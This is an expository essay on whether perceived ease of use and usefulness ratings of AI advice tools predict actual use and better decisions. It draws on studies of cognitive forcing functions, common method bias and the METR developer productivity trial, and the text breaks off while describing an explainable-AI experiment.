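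## What ease of use means when a tool gives advice

An antibiotic tool may save a doctor time and feel easier to use because it is quick to operate, or because she has stopped checking its recommendations. Davis defined ease of use as freedom from physical and mental effort, and he was thinking of office software. He did not design his questionnaire to measure the work of judging whether a system is right, which people who take advice from an AI have to do and people sending electronic mail did not.

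### Four kinds of effort

The effort of using an AI adviser falls into four parts, and Davis's six published items cover them unevenly.

| Effort | What the doctor does | Davis's items |
|---|---|---|
| Operating the tool | Opens it and enters the patient's details | Easy to learn, easy to control, flexible, easy to become skilful at |
| Reading the output | Works out which drug and dose it recommends, and why | Clear and understandable |
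| Checking the advice | Compares it with the patient's allergies, laboratory results and the guideline | None |
| Correcting the advice | Rejects the drug and finds a better one | None directly, though "easy to control" and "flexible" come close |

The doctor's answer to the sixth item, on whether the system is easy to use overall, depends on which parts of using it she has in mind. If she never checks the advice, her answer is unlikely to reflect how easy it is to check.

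Some of the statements that Davis first considered came closer to covering what is missing. One was that using electronic mail "requires a lot of my mental effort". It survived the card sorting, but he dropped it along with the other negatively worded items. The published scale therefore has no item on mental effort, one of the two things his original definition mentioned. Even the statements he discarded about errors and unexpected behaviour would not have covered the hardest case for a doctor, which is a wrong recommendation that looks normal.

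### Ten seconds or three minutes

Suppose a doctor working alone takes four minutes to choose an antibiotic and is right for 84 of 100 patients. Her tool is right for 80. If she accepts each recommendation after 10 seconds, she is also right for 80. If she spends three minutes checking each one, she corrects 12 of the tool's 20 mistakes but wrongly overrules 2 of its good recommendations, so she is right for 80 + 12 − 2, or 90. These numbers and the questionnaire scores below are invented.

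| | Alone | Accepts in 10 seconds | Checks for 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for 100 choices | 400 minutes | 17 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Right choices | 84 | 80 | 90 |
| Decision benefit | | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| Ease-of-use score | | 6.00 | 5.33 |
| Usefulness score | | 6.17 | 4.83 |

The doctor who skips the check rates the tool as easier to use, giving it 6 instead of 5 for clarity and 7 instead of 4 for ease overall. Her other four answers are the same because the screens and buttons are the same.

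The usefulness score differs more. Three of its six items cover working quickly, productivity and making the job easier, and she gives each a 7 if she skips the check and a 4 if she doesn't. Skipping it makes her a little uneasy, so she rates job performance and effectiveness 5 instead of 6. She still rates the tool 6 for usefulness overall, compared with 5 if she checks. She notices the time she saves with every patient, but she can't tell how many prescriptions she would have got right without the tool.

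Doctors who have stopped checking a tool's advice could rate it both easier to use and more useful after a redesign. A researcher who saw these scores might conclude that the new version was easier to use and that this had made it more useful, as Davis's model predicts.

### The argument that easier is better

Davis expected an easier system to improve job performance "all else being equal", because operating the system takes up part of the working day. Applied to advice, his reasoning needs three premises:

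1. An easier tool takes less of the user's time and attention.
2. The user puts what she saves into the rest of her work, including the decision.
3. The effort that the tool removed was not helping the decision.

If all of these are true, easier tools lead to better decisions. An easier tool takes less time and attention almost by definition. Whether the effort it saves was helping depends on what that effort was. Typing a patient's weight twice doesn't help a doctor prescribe better, but the doctor in the example gets 90 right instead of 80 only because she checks. The phrase "all else being equal" excludes her case, because skipping the check changes more than the amount of effort.

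### Making people think first

Researchers can test whether effort helps a decision by requiring more of it. One way to do this is with a cognitive forcing function, which interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think before seeing or accepting advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs have the same purpose.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an early test of forcing with AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. The researchers scripted the "AI" to misidentify the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people had no AI. Two simple designs showed a suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three forcing designs gave the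 same suggestion and explanation, but only after people clicked to see them, made their own choice, or waited 30 seconds. Each person completed two blocks of meals, with a different design in each.

| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
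| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I found this task difficult" (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Would like to use it frequently (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusts the AI's suggestions (1 to 5) | | 3.91 | 3.72 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48% when people chose which ingredient to remove. On the complete decision, which included the replacement, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People with no AI still did much better than either group on the meals the AI got wrong.

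The extra effort of the forcing designs helped people resist bad advice, but accuracy over all the meals hardly changed. The AI was right on three quarters of the meals. Judging from the averages, people chose the right ingredient on those meals about 72% of the time with a simple design and about 67% of the time with a forcing design, which roughly offset the gain on the other meals. The extra thought may have led some people to reject good suggestions as well as bad ones, and those who had to click for a suggestion may not always have looked.

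Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off: the designs that reduced over-reliance most got the worst ratings. The average ratings support this only weakly, because of the four ratings, only complexity clearly differed between simple and forcing designs. There is better evidence in the finding that people who trusted and liked the AI more did worse when it was wrong, although this may reflect differences between people as much as between designs.

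People with no AI saw only a photograph and two menus, yet they rated the system more complex than did people who also had suggestions and explanations to read. They were probably rating how hard it was to decide. If doctors do the same, a tool that makes the decision for them will get a good ease-of-use score regardless of how its screens are designed.

Forcing helps some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, it raised accuracy on the complete decision from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Accuracy among the rest rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations in that study, particularly among people who dislike effortful thinking.

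The kind of thinking a tool asks for also affects how much people over-rely on it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing before judging its draft. One design asked them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another asked what would happen if a key step changed, and a third asked for both. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental load. But people found the what-if questions more helpful, so a company that chose between the designs by asking its users would have picked a less effective one.

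### Better briefs and lower ratings

Another experiment compared ratings with results over a longer piece of work. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 people each write two business briefs with a chatbot. For the first brief, 153 of them used a metacognitive scaffold, a set of panels that made them plan before the AI wrote anything. One panel asked what message they wanted to convey, to whom and with what result, and the next helped them break the task into parts. The other 144 used an ordinary chat window. Everyone wrote the second brief without the scaffold.

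An AI judge scored the briefs from 1 to 4. The scaffold raised the average score for the first brief by 0.09, a modest gain of about 0.29 standard deviations. Human raters, who read a sample of the briefs with their original formatting, put the gain at 0.44. But people with the scaffold rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt 0.25 points less in control. They reported a mental load of 4.71 out of 10, compared with 3.96 in the other group, and took 27.8 minutes instead of 16.4. On the second brief, the two groups reported similar loads and took about the same time, but those who had used the scaffold still scored 0.07 higher.

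Kewenig and colleagues conclude that how easy a tool feels can understate its value, and that studies of AI should measure performance as well as opinions. They compare their result with research on teaching that found students learn more from demanding classes but think they have learned less. Their participants also misjudged how their own work had changed. They reported breaking the task into smaller steps but not setting clearer goals, although their later instructions to the AI improved in both respects. Kewenig and colleagues suggest that people can see a list of steps, whereas a clearer goal may just feel like knowing what they want.

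The lower helpfulness ratings may still have been reasonable. Nobody wrote the same brief with and without the scaffold, so people could not see what it had added. They may also have subtracted the effort from the benefit when rating helpfulness, as Davis suspected people do. For many kinds of work, a gain of 0.09 of a point does not justify eleven extra minutes, while a gain of 0.44 might. The AI judge's scores matched the human raters' scores only moderately, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

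Most of the additional load came from prompting, managing the AI and keeping track of ideas. Developing the arguments was not clearly harder. Filling in the panels is part of operating the tool, and ease-of-use items measure that kind of effort best. The scaffold would therefore probably have scored lower on a standard questionnaire because of the feature that improved the briefs. Some of the effort of operating a tool can be useful because it makes people work out what they want.

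The second brief also suggests that people may not put the effort they save back into their work. With the plain chat window, participants spent an average of about 11 minutes on it, although the session allowed up to 80 minutes and the best briefs earned a £20 bonus. Of the 297 participants, 119 pasted in much of the task's wording as their instructions. A doctor who has to answer for her patients might use the spare time better than these paid online volunteers, who were writing for an imaginary client, but designers can't assume she will.

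### GutGPT

*Assessing the Usability of GutGPT* (Chan, You and colleagues, 2023) reports an early medical simulation that measured both perceived ease of use and intention to use. GutGPT was a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 that answered questions about bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians and medical students worked in small teams with a mannequin as the patient, and decided whether to discharge it, keep it for observation or admit it for treatment. In this part of the study, 31 participants had a dashboard that predicted the patient's risk and showed how the prediction changed with different details. Another 24 had both the dashboard and GutGPT.

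Perceived ease of use rose most in the group with the GutGPT chatbot, but intention to use AI decision support rose most in the group with only the dashboard. These were interim results from a trial that was still recruiting, and Chan and colleagues did no statistical tests, so the difference in intention may be due to chance. The survey also asked about AI decision support in general, so it is hard to know whether the chatbot group was rating GutGPT, the dashboard or AI decision support as a whole.

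Interviews revealed some of what the ratings had missed. According to *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems for Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding on Clinician Trust*, a 2024 interim report, participants said a chatbot felt familiar, but they had trouble thinking of what to ask it. They also said citations were important. Citations give a doctor somewhere to start checking the chatbot's advice, though they do little to make it easier to operate.

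### When effort keeps people away

Effort still matters because a tool that is too tiresome to use helps nobody, which is why Davis studied use. Kewenig and colleagues expect people to decline an optional tool that feels unhelpful, even if it would have improved their work. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites evidence that forcing can also backfire by making people more inclined to accept what an AI tells them. It also mentions alert fatigue, in which physicians who see too many warnings stop paying attention to them.

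A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If the benefit is about the same whenever the doctor uses the tool, then

total benefit = share of cases in which she uses it × decision benefit when she does

With careful checking, the tool in the example adds 6 right prescriptions for every 100 uses. If she finds the checking so tedious that she opens the tool for only 10 of 100 patients, it adds 0.6. A less demanding version that added only 2 per 100 uses, but that she opened for 80 patients, would add 1.6, so the easier tool would be better for patients. But when she accepts everything unchecked, the tool loses 4 right prescriptions per 100 uses, and making it more inviting increases the loss because she uses it more often.

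Users can sometimes check a tool's advice with little effort. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task unaided. The doctor in the example can check the advice in three minutes, and working out the answer alone would take her four. If checking took five minutes, she would have little reason to do it. A designer could shorten the check by showing the patient's allergies and laboratory results beside the recommendation, which would make the tool easier to use and the decisions better.

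The tool could also flag the recommendations that most need checking. Suppose it flags 30 of the 100 patients, including 15 of the 20 for whom its recommendation is wrong. If the doctor checks only those 30, and checks as accurately as before, she gets about 89 prescriptions right in 102 minutes, compared with 90 in 300 minutes when she checks everyone.

A hospital that wants to know whether doctors still check the tool's recommendations would have to ask about it separately, for instance by having them rate how easily they can tell that a recommendation is wrong. It could also record how long doctors take to prescribe after seeing a recommendation. If that time falls while the ease score rises, doctors are checking either faster or less, and the hospital would need to look at the prescriptions to know which.

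## Whether the answers predict use or only other answers

A hospital that gives its doctors Davis's questionnaire usually wants to know whether they will use the antibiotic tool next month. Acceptance studies assume that people who rate a system as more useful go on to use it more. The best test is to compare ratings with computer logs of use, which don't depend on what the same people say about themselves. Davis could not get logs, so his correlations of 0.63 and 0.85 relate people's ratings to their own reports or predictions of use. Robey found that salespeople's ratings correlated strongly with company records, but most later evidence from logs shows a much weaker relationship.

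### When the computer keeps the record

Straub, Limayem and Karahanna-Evaristo (1995), in *Measuring System Usage*, compared people's reported use of a voice mail system with the computer's records. The two measures were not strongly related, although the researchers had expected them to agree. Beliefs about usefulness and ease of use were related to reported use, but distinctly less to recorded use. Straub and colleagues admitted that they were tempted to dismiss the research confirming TAM as a product of self-reporting, but they did not, because several other explanations would leave the model intact.

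Szajna (1996), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, asked people about an electronic mail system and measured their actual use of it 15 weeks later. The model predicted people's intentions well, but Szajna concluded that self-reported use may not be a suitable substitute for actual use. Researchers who repeated the voice mail comparison on a web-based system again found that reported and logged use were distinct, though more closely related than in the voice mail study.

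*Does the Technology Acceptance Model Predict Actual Use?* (Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 79 empirical studies. Intention to use a technology was likely to correlate with actual use, but perceived usefulness and ease of use were less likely to. The reviewers counted the studies that found a correlation rather than averaging its size, and they accepted both self-reported and logged use, so their result doesn't show how much the correlation depends on which measure is used.

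Self-reported use may differ from logged use because people remember badly or because the two measure different things. *Biases in Retrospective Self-Reports of Time Use* reports that 401 managers and professionals estimated their computer use at 3.9 hours a day on average. Their logged interactive use averaged 2.7 hours, but they were connected for 4.0 hours, close to their estimate. A doctor who leaves the antibiotic tool open all morning and consults it twice could honestly report either a morning's use or two consultations.

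An error in the average does not by itself distort a correlation. If every doctor overstated her use by an hour, the heaviest users would still report the most. The trouble starts when the error depends on what people think of the tool, as in this invented example with four doctors:

| Usefulness rating | Logged uses last month | Reported uses last month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 16 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 |
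| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 |

The two doctors who like the tool remember using it four more times than they did, and the other two remember using it four fewer times. Reported and logged use both average 10, so comparing the averages would not reveal these errors. But the correlation between perceived usefulness and use is 0 when use is taken from the logs and 0.85 when it is taken from the doctors' reports.

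Logs can also understate how well a belief predicts use. An infection specialist who thinks the tool only moderately useful may open it for 20 of her 40 patients, while a surgeon who thinks it very useful opens it for all 3 of his. The log shows 20 uses for the specialist and 3 for the surgeon. A fairer measure would be the share of suitable patients for whom each doctor opened the tool.

### One person, one form

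Common method bias is the distortion that results when researchers measure two things in the same way. Sharma, Yetton and Crawford (2009), in *Estimating the Effect of Common Method Variance*, divide the correlation in a study into three parts:

observed correlation = correlation between the things themselves + spurious correlation from the shared method + other error

When doctors rate a tool's usefulness and their own use of it on the same form, part of the correlation between the two answers can be spurious. A doctor who has called the tool useful may be reluctant to admit that she hardly opens it, because she wants her answers to be consistent. If both questions offer seven boxes from "disagree" to "agree", a habit of ticking boxes near one end affects both answers. This habit affects answers to vague questions more than answers about facts that somebody could check. If she answers everything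 in one sitting, her mood that day also affects all her answers.

The effect can be large even when the habit is fairly weak. Suppose that usefulness and use each have a variance of 1 and a true correlation of 0.20, and that a ticking habit unrelated to either adds the same amount to both of a person's answers, with a variance of 0.5 across people. The observed correlation is then

(0.20 + 0.50) / (1 + 0.50) = 0.47

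If the researcher measures use from a log instead, the habit affects only the usefulness rating, and the correlation is 0.20 / √(1.50 × 1), or 0.16. In this example, the questionnaire more than doubles the true correlation. The log slightly understates it because the habit makes the usefulness ratings less precise.

### Seventy-five sets of results

Sharma and colleagues estimated the bias by comparing studies that measured use in different ways. They collected 76 correlations between usefulness and use from 50 publications, including dissertations, and discarded one extreme negative result. The remaining 75 averaged 0.36, but they ranged from 0.04 to 0.68, and chance differences between samples explained only about 18% of the variation.

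All the studies had measured usefulness on similar rating scales. Sharma and colleagues therefore sorted them by how they had measured use, and predicted that the correlation between usefulness and use would be higher when the measure of use was more like a usefulness item. The last two columns below are calculated from their averages. The final column assumes that ratings and use both follow a bell curve, and a figure of 50 would mean that the rating gave the hospital no information about use.

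| Measure of use | Example | Average correlation with usefulness | Variation in common | Of 100 people with above-median ratings, how many are above-median users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | Computer record of time spent | 0.16 | 3% | 55 |
| Reported as a number | "How many hours did you spend last week on this system?" | 0.29 | 8% | 59 |
| Reported on a frequency scale | "How often do you use this system?" | 0.42 | 18% | 64 |
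| Reported as agreement | "I use the system regularly" | 0.59 | 35% | 70 |

The rows fell in the predicted order, and each difference between neighbouring rows was larger than chance would readily explain. How use was measured accounted for 56% of the variation between studies. Whether respondents were students, the usefulness scale and the publication venue together accounted for less than 8%.

This is good evidence that the usual questionnaires exaggerate how well usefulness predicts use, but weaker evidence about the size of the true relation. Fewer than 13 of the 75 sets of results used logs, and nobody assigned measures to studies at random, so studies with logs may have differed in other ways. The four measures may also capture different things. A doctor who agrees that she uses the tool "regularly" could mean that it has become part of her routine, which a count of minutes would miss.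 Sharma and colleagues acknowledge a version of this objection, noting that some scholars think a thing cannot be fully separated from the method of measuring it.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated what the correlation would be with no method bias, and got 0.01 after adjusting for differences between the studies. That figure deserves less weight than the 0.16, which is the average correlation found by researchers who used logs. The 0.01 is the starting value of a line fitted through a handful of ranked categories, and they say it needs correcting for other measurement errors.

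Malhotra and colleagues (2006) take an opposing view in *Common Method Variance in IS Research*. They surveyed 227 people and concluded that method bias was present in research on information systems but not substantial. One technique they used was the marker variable, a question that should be unrelated to the others, so that any correlation with it is a sign of bias. A marker can detect a general habit of ticking high numbers, but it is unlikely to detect a doctor's wish to seem consistent about the antibiotic tool, because the marker question is not about the tool. Sharma and colleagues avoid this weakness by comparing different measures of use, though they have to compare across different studies.

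### Words that go together

The questionnaire items for usefulness and use are also worded similarly. Someone who agrees that she finds a system useful will probably agree that she uses it, if only because the two words are so close in meaning. In *Controlling for Lexical Closeness in Survey Research*, Gefen and Larsen (2017) tested how far such closeness could produce TAM's pattern without any respondents.

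They used latent semantic analysis, which starts by counting how often each word occurs in each of a large number of texts. It then compresses the counts so that words used in similar contexts end up close together, even if they never occur in the same text. A researcher can place a whole questionnaire item among these words and calculate how close it is to every other item. The resulting table of similarities looks much like a survey's table of correlations, and the researcher can fit the same model to both.

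Gefen and Larsen could reconstruct the model to a significant degree from newspaper articles unrelated to the surveys. They suggest that a significant part of the variation in survey results may come from how words occur together in the language, whatever theory is being tested. Even a doctor who read each item attentively would produce this pattern if she gave similar answers to statements she understood to be similar.

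But the model fitted real survey answers significantly better than it fitted the similarities between words, so people's answers contained something that the newspapers did not. Gefen and Larsen saw their result as a credit to the quality of TAM's methods rather than a criticism. They proposed a way to control statistically for the closeness of the items, so that researchers could test whether two beliefs are still related after allowing for the words that express them.

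Large language models now make this kind of check easier before a survey begins. *Revealing the influence of semantic similarity on survey responses* (2025) describes a method for generating artificial answers from the meaning of questionnaire items. These answers formed the same groups of items as human answers did and helped identify relations between groups that similar wording might have inflated. If artificial answers generated only from the items' meaning show the same link between usefulness and intention as doctors' answers about an antibiotic tool, the link is poor evidence about the tool.

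Wording cannot explain a correlation with logged use in this way, because a log contains no statements to agree with. The correlation of 0.16 that Sharma and colleagues found with logged use is therefore more informative than its size suggests. The correlation of 0.59 for agreement items may be affected by wording as well as by the other kinds of method bias.

### The quarrel of 2007

By 2007, researchers had published many tests of TAM. In *Quo vadis, TAM?*, Benbasat and Barki (2007) objected that researchers kept proving that usefulness influences use, which they thought the field already knew "almost to the point of certainty." They set problems such as method bias outside the scope of their article, so their certainty rested partly on the correlations that Sharma and colleagues would soon question.

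Their main complaint was that perceived usefulness had become a "black box". Davis had told one of them that the model began partly with a software developer asking why people used a system with a very well-designed interface so little. The answer was that they did not think it was useful. The natural next question is what would make it useful, but few researchers had tried to find out. A rating of 6 for the antibiotic tool doesn't show whether the doctor values the choice of drug, the dose calculation or the list of allergies, so its makers would not know which to improve.

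Researchers had tried to explain what makes people see a system as useful, but mostly by adding more beliefs to the model. Benbasat and Barki list 15 additions, including trust, image, job relevance and computer anxiety. TAM2's finding that people see a system as useful if they think its output is good, for example, still leaves designers to work out what makes people think the output is good. Benbasat and Barki argue that reusing the same questionnaires from study to study creates an illusion that knowledge is accumulating.

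They also thought that the model had narrowed researchers' view of what happens after people accept a system. Most studies measured the amount or frequency of use. A doctor who opens the tool ten times to copy its recommendation gets the same score as one who opens it ten times to test her own reasoning, although perhaps only the second is learning from it. Researchers paid little attention to how people learn a system, adapt it or find new purposes for it, or to how using it affects their performance.

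Benbasat and Barki recommended that researchers return to the theory of planned behaviour, Ajzen's successor to the theory of reasoned action, which allows for different beliefs in different settings. They also wanted broader measures of use, repeated measurements over time and more research on design. Their last recommendation, the most relevant to a hospital choosing an AI tool, was that researchers should, where possible, find out whether a system is useful as well as whether people think it is.

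Goodhue (2007), in *Comment on Benbasat and Barki's "Quo Vadis TAM" article*, agreed that it was time to look elsewhere but credited Davis with a convincing answer to a question the field badly needed answered, why individuals use systems. Goodhue argued that to explain what makes a system useful, researchers had to study the user's task as well as the system, since nobody can judge the design of a hammer without knowing whether the job is to drive a nail or saw a plank. He called the match between the two task–technology fit. In his account, the fit people perceive affects how useful they think a system is, and so whether they use it, while the actual fit determines whether using it improves their performance.

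Goodhue considered the assumption that more use is better to be the model's most serious blind spot, because people can use a system more without performing better. His example was Pentland's 1989 study of a computer system for tax auditors at the US Internal Revenue Service. The auditors received the system well, and many used it extensively, but Pentland found no link between their overall use and their performance. Auditors who used the word processor and tax calculator more tended to perform better, while those who used the database and spreadsheet more tended to perform worse. Even a perfect correlation between usefulness ratings and logged use would not have shown how use related to performance.

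In *Veni, Vidi, Vici*, Straub and Burton-Jones (2008) accepted the complaint about the black box and thought that use also needed closer examination. But they disputed the near certainty that usefulness strongly influences use. Nobody had properly tested TAM for common method bias, so its links might be products of the method. They called for simpler models and for meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies and which Sharma and colleagues then provided. Straub and Burton-Jones had the stronger argument on this point. The later results don't show that usefulness has no effect on use, but an average correlation of 0.16 between usefulness and logged use is hard to reconcile with near certainty that the effect is strong.

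Richard Bagozzi, who had worked with Davis on the 14-week study, criticised the model in the same year. He thought researchers had uncritically accepted the step from intention to behaviour. Lim (2018), in *Dialectic Antidotes to Critics of the Technology Acceptance Model*, lists this among the main criticisms of the model, along with its neglect of social influences and of self-regulation, the work of keeping oneself to a plan. A doctor may sincerely intend to consult the antibiotic tool for every infection, then forget on a busy night or defer to a senior colleague who has already chosen the drug. Her usefulness rating and stated intention can both accurately reflect what she thinks, but neither measures whether she used the tool.

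Lim nevertheless defends the continued use of TAM, which had more than 79,000 citations on Google Scholar by the end of 2017. He offers no new data, but argues that researchers should treat usefulness and ease of use as a basic model and add whatever matters in a particular setting, such as privacy, enjoyment or social pressure. This addresses the criticism that the model is too narrow, but most of his additions are also beliefs, so the model would still be open to the criticism that it explains beliefs by other beliefs.

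Lim's proposal on method is stronger. Most tests of TAM apply regression to survey answers, but Lim recommends experiments in which researchers change a system and observe the effect on what people think and do. A hospital could randomly give half its doctors a version of the antibiotic tool that shows the patient's laboratory results beside the recommendation, then compare the two groups' usefulness ratings and usage logs. The hospital would then know which feature had caused any difference, and whether a change that raises the ratings also raises use.

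### Surveys that stop at intention

Many surveys of AI tools don't measure use. Researchers ask people whether AI is useful and whether they intend to use it, then report how well the first answer predicts the second. Yousafzai, Foxall and Pallister (2007), in *Technology acceptance*, had already found that research on TAM concentrated on intentions and self-reported use, and questioned whether this emphasis was justified.

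An intention item such as "I plan to use the tool" has most of the features that inflated the correlations in the meta-analysis. The same person answers it in the same sitting as the usefulness and ease-of-use items, usually on the same scale from "disagree" to "agree", and there is no record to check the answer against. Sharma and colleagues did not study intentions, so the size of the bias in intention items is unknown, but by their reasoning it should be considerable.

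A model can also predict intentions well but use poorly. UTAUT explained about 70% of the variation in people's intentions, a figure that measures how closely their survey answers relate to one another. Davis and colleagues found that intentions after a one-hour introduction explained about 12% of the variation in use 14 weeks later. If the beliefs in the model affect use only through intention, and both figures hold in the same setting, the model would explain 70% of 12%, or roughly 8%, of the variation in use.

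Survey answers are still useful before a tool exists, when nobody can log its use and a developer has to begin with what people say they want. Intentions also predict use to some extent, so a hospital should hesitate to buy a tool that nearly all its doctors say they would never open. But the hospital can't treat a high average intention score as a forecast of how often doctors will open the tool.

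Comparing people's opinions of an AI tool with records of their use is more informative. The clinicians at Penda Health praised AI Consult in interviews but used it in only 47% of visits. This comparison covers the clinicians as a group, so it doesn't show whether those who praised the tool most also used it most.

In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, people who had already worked with the chatbot were more likely to choose it for easy tasks and to think it was faster, when it was actually slower. A usefulness rating might have predicted their choices quite well. If so, it would have been because they acted on a mistaken belief, and the tool's introduction would have looked successful from the logs alone.

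AI tools should make better studies easy, since most already run on computers that can record when a recommendation appears and what the user does next. The hospital could collect usefulness ratings after the demonstration and, with the doctors' consent, match each doctor's rating to her log over the following three months. It would need to count the patients for whom she could have used the tool, so that the specialist's use could be compared with the surgeon's. It would also need to leave out any recommendation that opens automatically, because the hospital, not the doctor, chose to open it.

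## Whether a high usefulness rating shows better decisions

A hospital buys the antibiotic tool to improve doctors' prescribing. Its logs can show whether doctors open the tool, but neither the logs nor a rating of 6 out of 7 for usefulness shows that prescriptions have improved. In the 1989 article that introduced his scales, Davis warned that perceived usefulness and ease of use are people's own appraisals of performance and effort, which may not match the facts. He measured them because they influence behaviour, not as substitutes for objective measures. People may ignore a system that would improve their work because they do not see the improvement, or adopt one that makes their work worse because they overrate it.

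Davis pointed to several studies in which perceived and actual performance differed. One work he cited, *Decision Support System Effectiveness*, described the benefit of decision support systems as still unproven. Earlier claims of their usefulness rested largely on anecdotes and case studies, and the few laboratory experiments had given mixed results.

Researchers nevertheless kept using ratings in place of performance measures. In *Understanding User Evaluations of Information Systems*, Goodhue explained that organisations spend millions on systems to improve performance, but objective measures of success are extremely hard to obtain. He also found surprisingly weak evidence that ratings could replace them, so he proposed asking users the narrower question of how well a system fits their task. A survey of 259 users in nine companies strongly supported his claim that people can judge this.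 But a doctor who knows whether the tool covers the infections she treats may still not know how many of her prescriptions it has improved.

### Four premises

The step from a high rating to better decisions needs four premises:

1. People can tell how well they would have done without the tool.
2. Their ratings report that comparison, rather than how much they like the tool or how easy it is to use.
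3. When people rate one tool above another, the higher-rated tool helps them more.
4. What people count as good performance is the outcome that matters.

A hospital can choose the better of two tools using usefulness ratings that are too inaccurate to show whether it should use either. Suppose doctors overestimate the benefit of every tool by 10 correct prescriptions in 100. A tool that adds 5 seems to add 15, and a tool that loses 3 seems to add 7. The doctors would still rank the two correctly, so the hospital would choose the better one. But if only the worse tool were available, the same doctors would recommend it, and prescribing would get worse.

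### Knowing how you would have done alone

In METR's first trial with software developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually increased their time by 19%.

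Becker and colleagues calculated the slowdown from the hours that developers reported for each task, so the developers' own data contradicted their judgment. Other ways of measuring the outcome gave similar results. The developers were wrong only in comparing work with AI to work without it. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would be long, and their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not.

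Comparing work done with and without a tool is hard even for someone with a perfect memory. Each developer did about 15 tasks, eight or nine with AI and seven without, and never did the same task both ways. If the standard deviation of task lengths is about as large as their average, chance alone could easily make the average task in one group take 50% longer than in the other, which would hide a 19% change. A doctor has the same difficulty. If she treats 100 patients with the tool and 100 without it, and chooses the right drug for about 70% either way, the number of correct choices in the two groups will often differ by six or seven by chance.

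The developers' average estimate was 39 percentage points too favourable to AI. A lack of evidence alone would not explain this, because it would lead some people to guess too high and others too low. Their prior beliefs may have influenced their estimates after the study, which were close to their forecasts. People who had not taken part were also optimistic: economists predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

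The developers' behaviour, like their estimates, suggests that they could not tell when AI was slowing them down. They were free not to use it even when it was allowed, so they could have avoided much of the lost time if they had known which tasks it slowed. They may, however, have thought the slower way of working was worth it for other reasons.

The trial studied coding with early-2025 tools on large, mature projects that the developers knew very well. It did not measure how much time current tools save, and METR's 2026 data suggest that AI had begun to speed up similar work. If a tool now saves a developer half her time, her belief that it saves time is true, regardless of why she believes it. The trial is still good evidence that experienced people can use a tool for many hours and be wrong about whether it is helping. However, the developers estimated the tools' effect on their time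 and did not answer Davis's questionnaire.

People can also fail to notice that a tool has helped them. *DSS Effectiveness in Marketing Resource Allocation Decisions* describes laboratory experiments in which people decided how to allocate sales effort and which customers to target. Those who had a high-quality decision support system made objectively better decisions than those who had only Microsoft Excel, but they did not necessarily have a higher opinion of their decisions or of how they had reached them. Since ratings can be too low as well as too high, a hospital can't correct its doctors' ratings by subtracting a fixed amount for optimism.

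Research on how well people know their own abilities provides indirect evidence. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three studies in which participants both rated their knowledge of AI and took a test of it. The correlation was 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156), so self-ratings barely predicted test scores. All three studies came from one research programme, and the correlation and p-value reported for the largest are inconsistent. The studies also measured general competence with AI, not AI's effect on particular decisions, so a doctor may overrate her knowledge of AI and still be right that a tool caught an allergy she had missed.

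### Whether the rating reports help or liking

Even a doctor who could make the comparison might base the rating on something else. *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control* examined what can inflate the expectations of people using a decision support system. Those who expected more success were more satisfied, in a better mood and less inclined to think further before their final decision. But when expectations varied because of an illusion of control, decision performance did not vary with them. If a good mood also raises usefulness ratings, a system could get higher ratings by making people feel in control, without improving their decisions.

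The developers in METR's trial may have mistaken ease for speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort. Becker and colleagues found from screen recordings that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. The share spent doing nothing visible also rose slightly. Time spent reading an AI's code may feel shorter than the same amount of time spent writing one's own. The researchers considered whether developers were slower partly because they traded speed for ease, but found the evidence unclear.

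An older experiment shows how closely people's opinions of a tool's helpfulness can follow their other opinions. In 2020, researchers designing explanations for AI advice often judged them by whether people trusted and preferred them. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these opinions predict performance. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and were asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time recommended an answer.

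For half the meals, 65 of the participants saw a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised (a "deductive explanation"). For the other half, they saw photographs of four meals the AI had classed as similar (an "inductive explanation").

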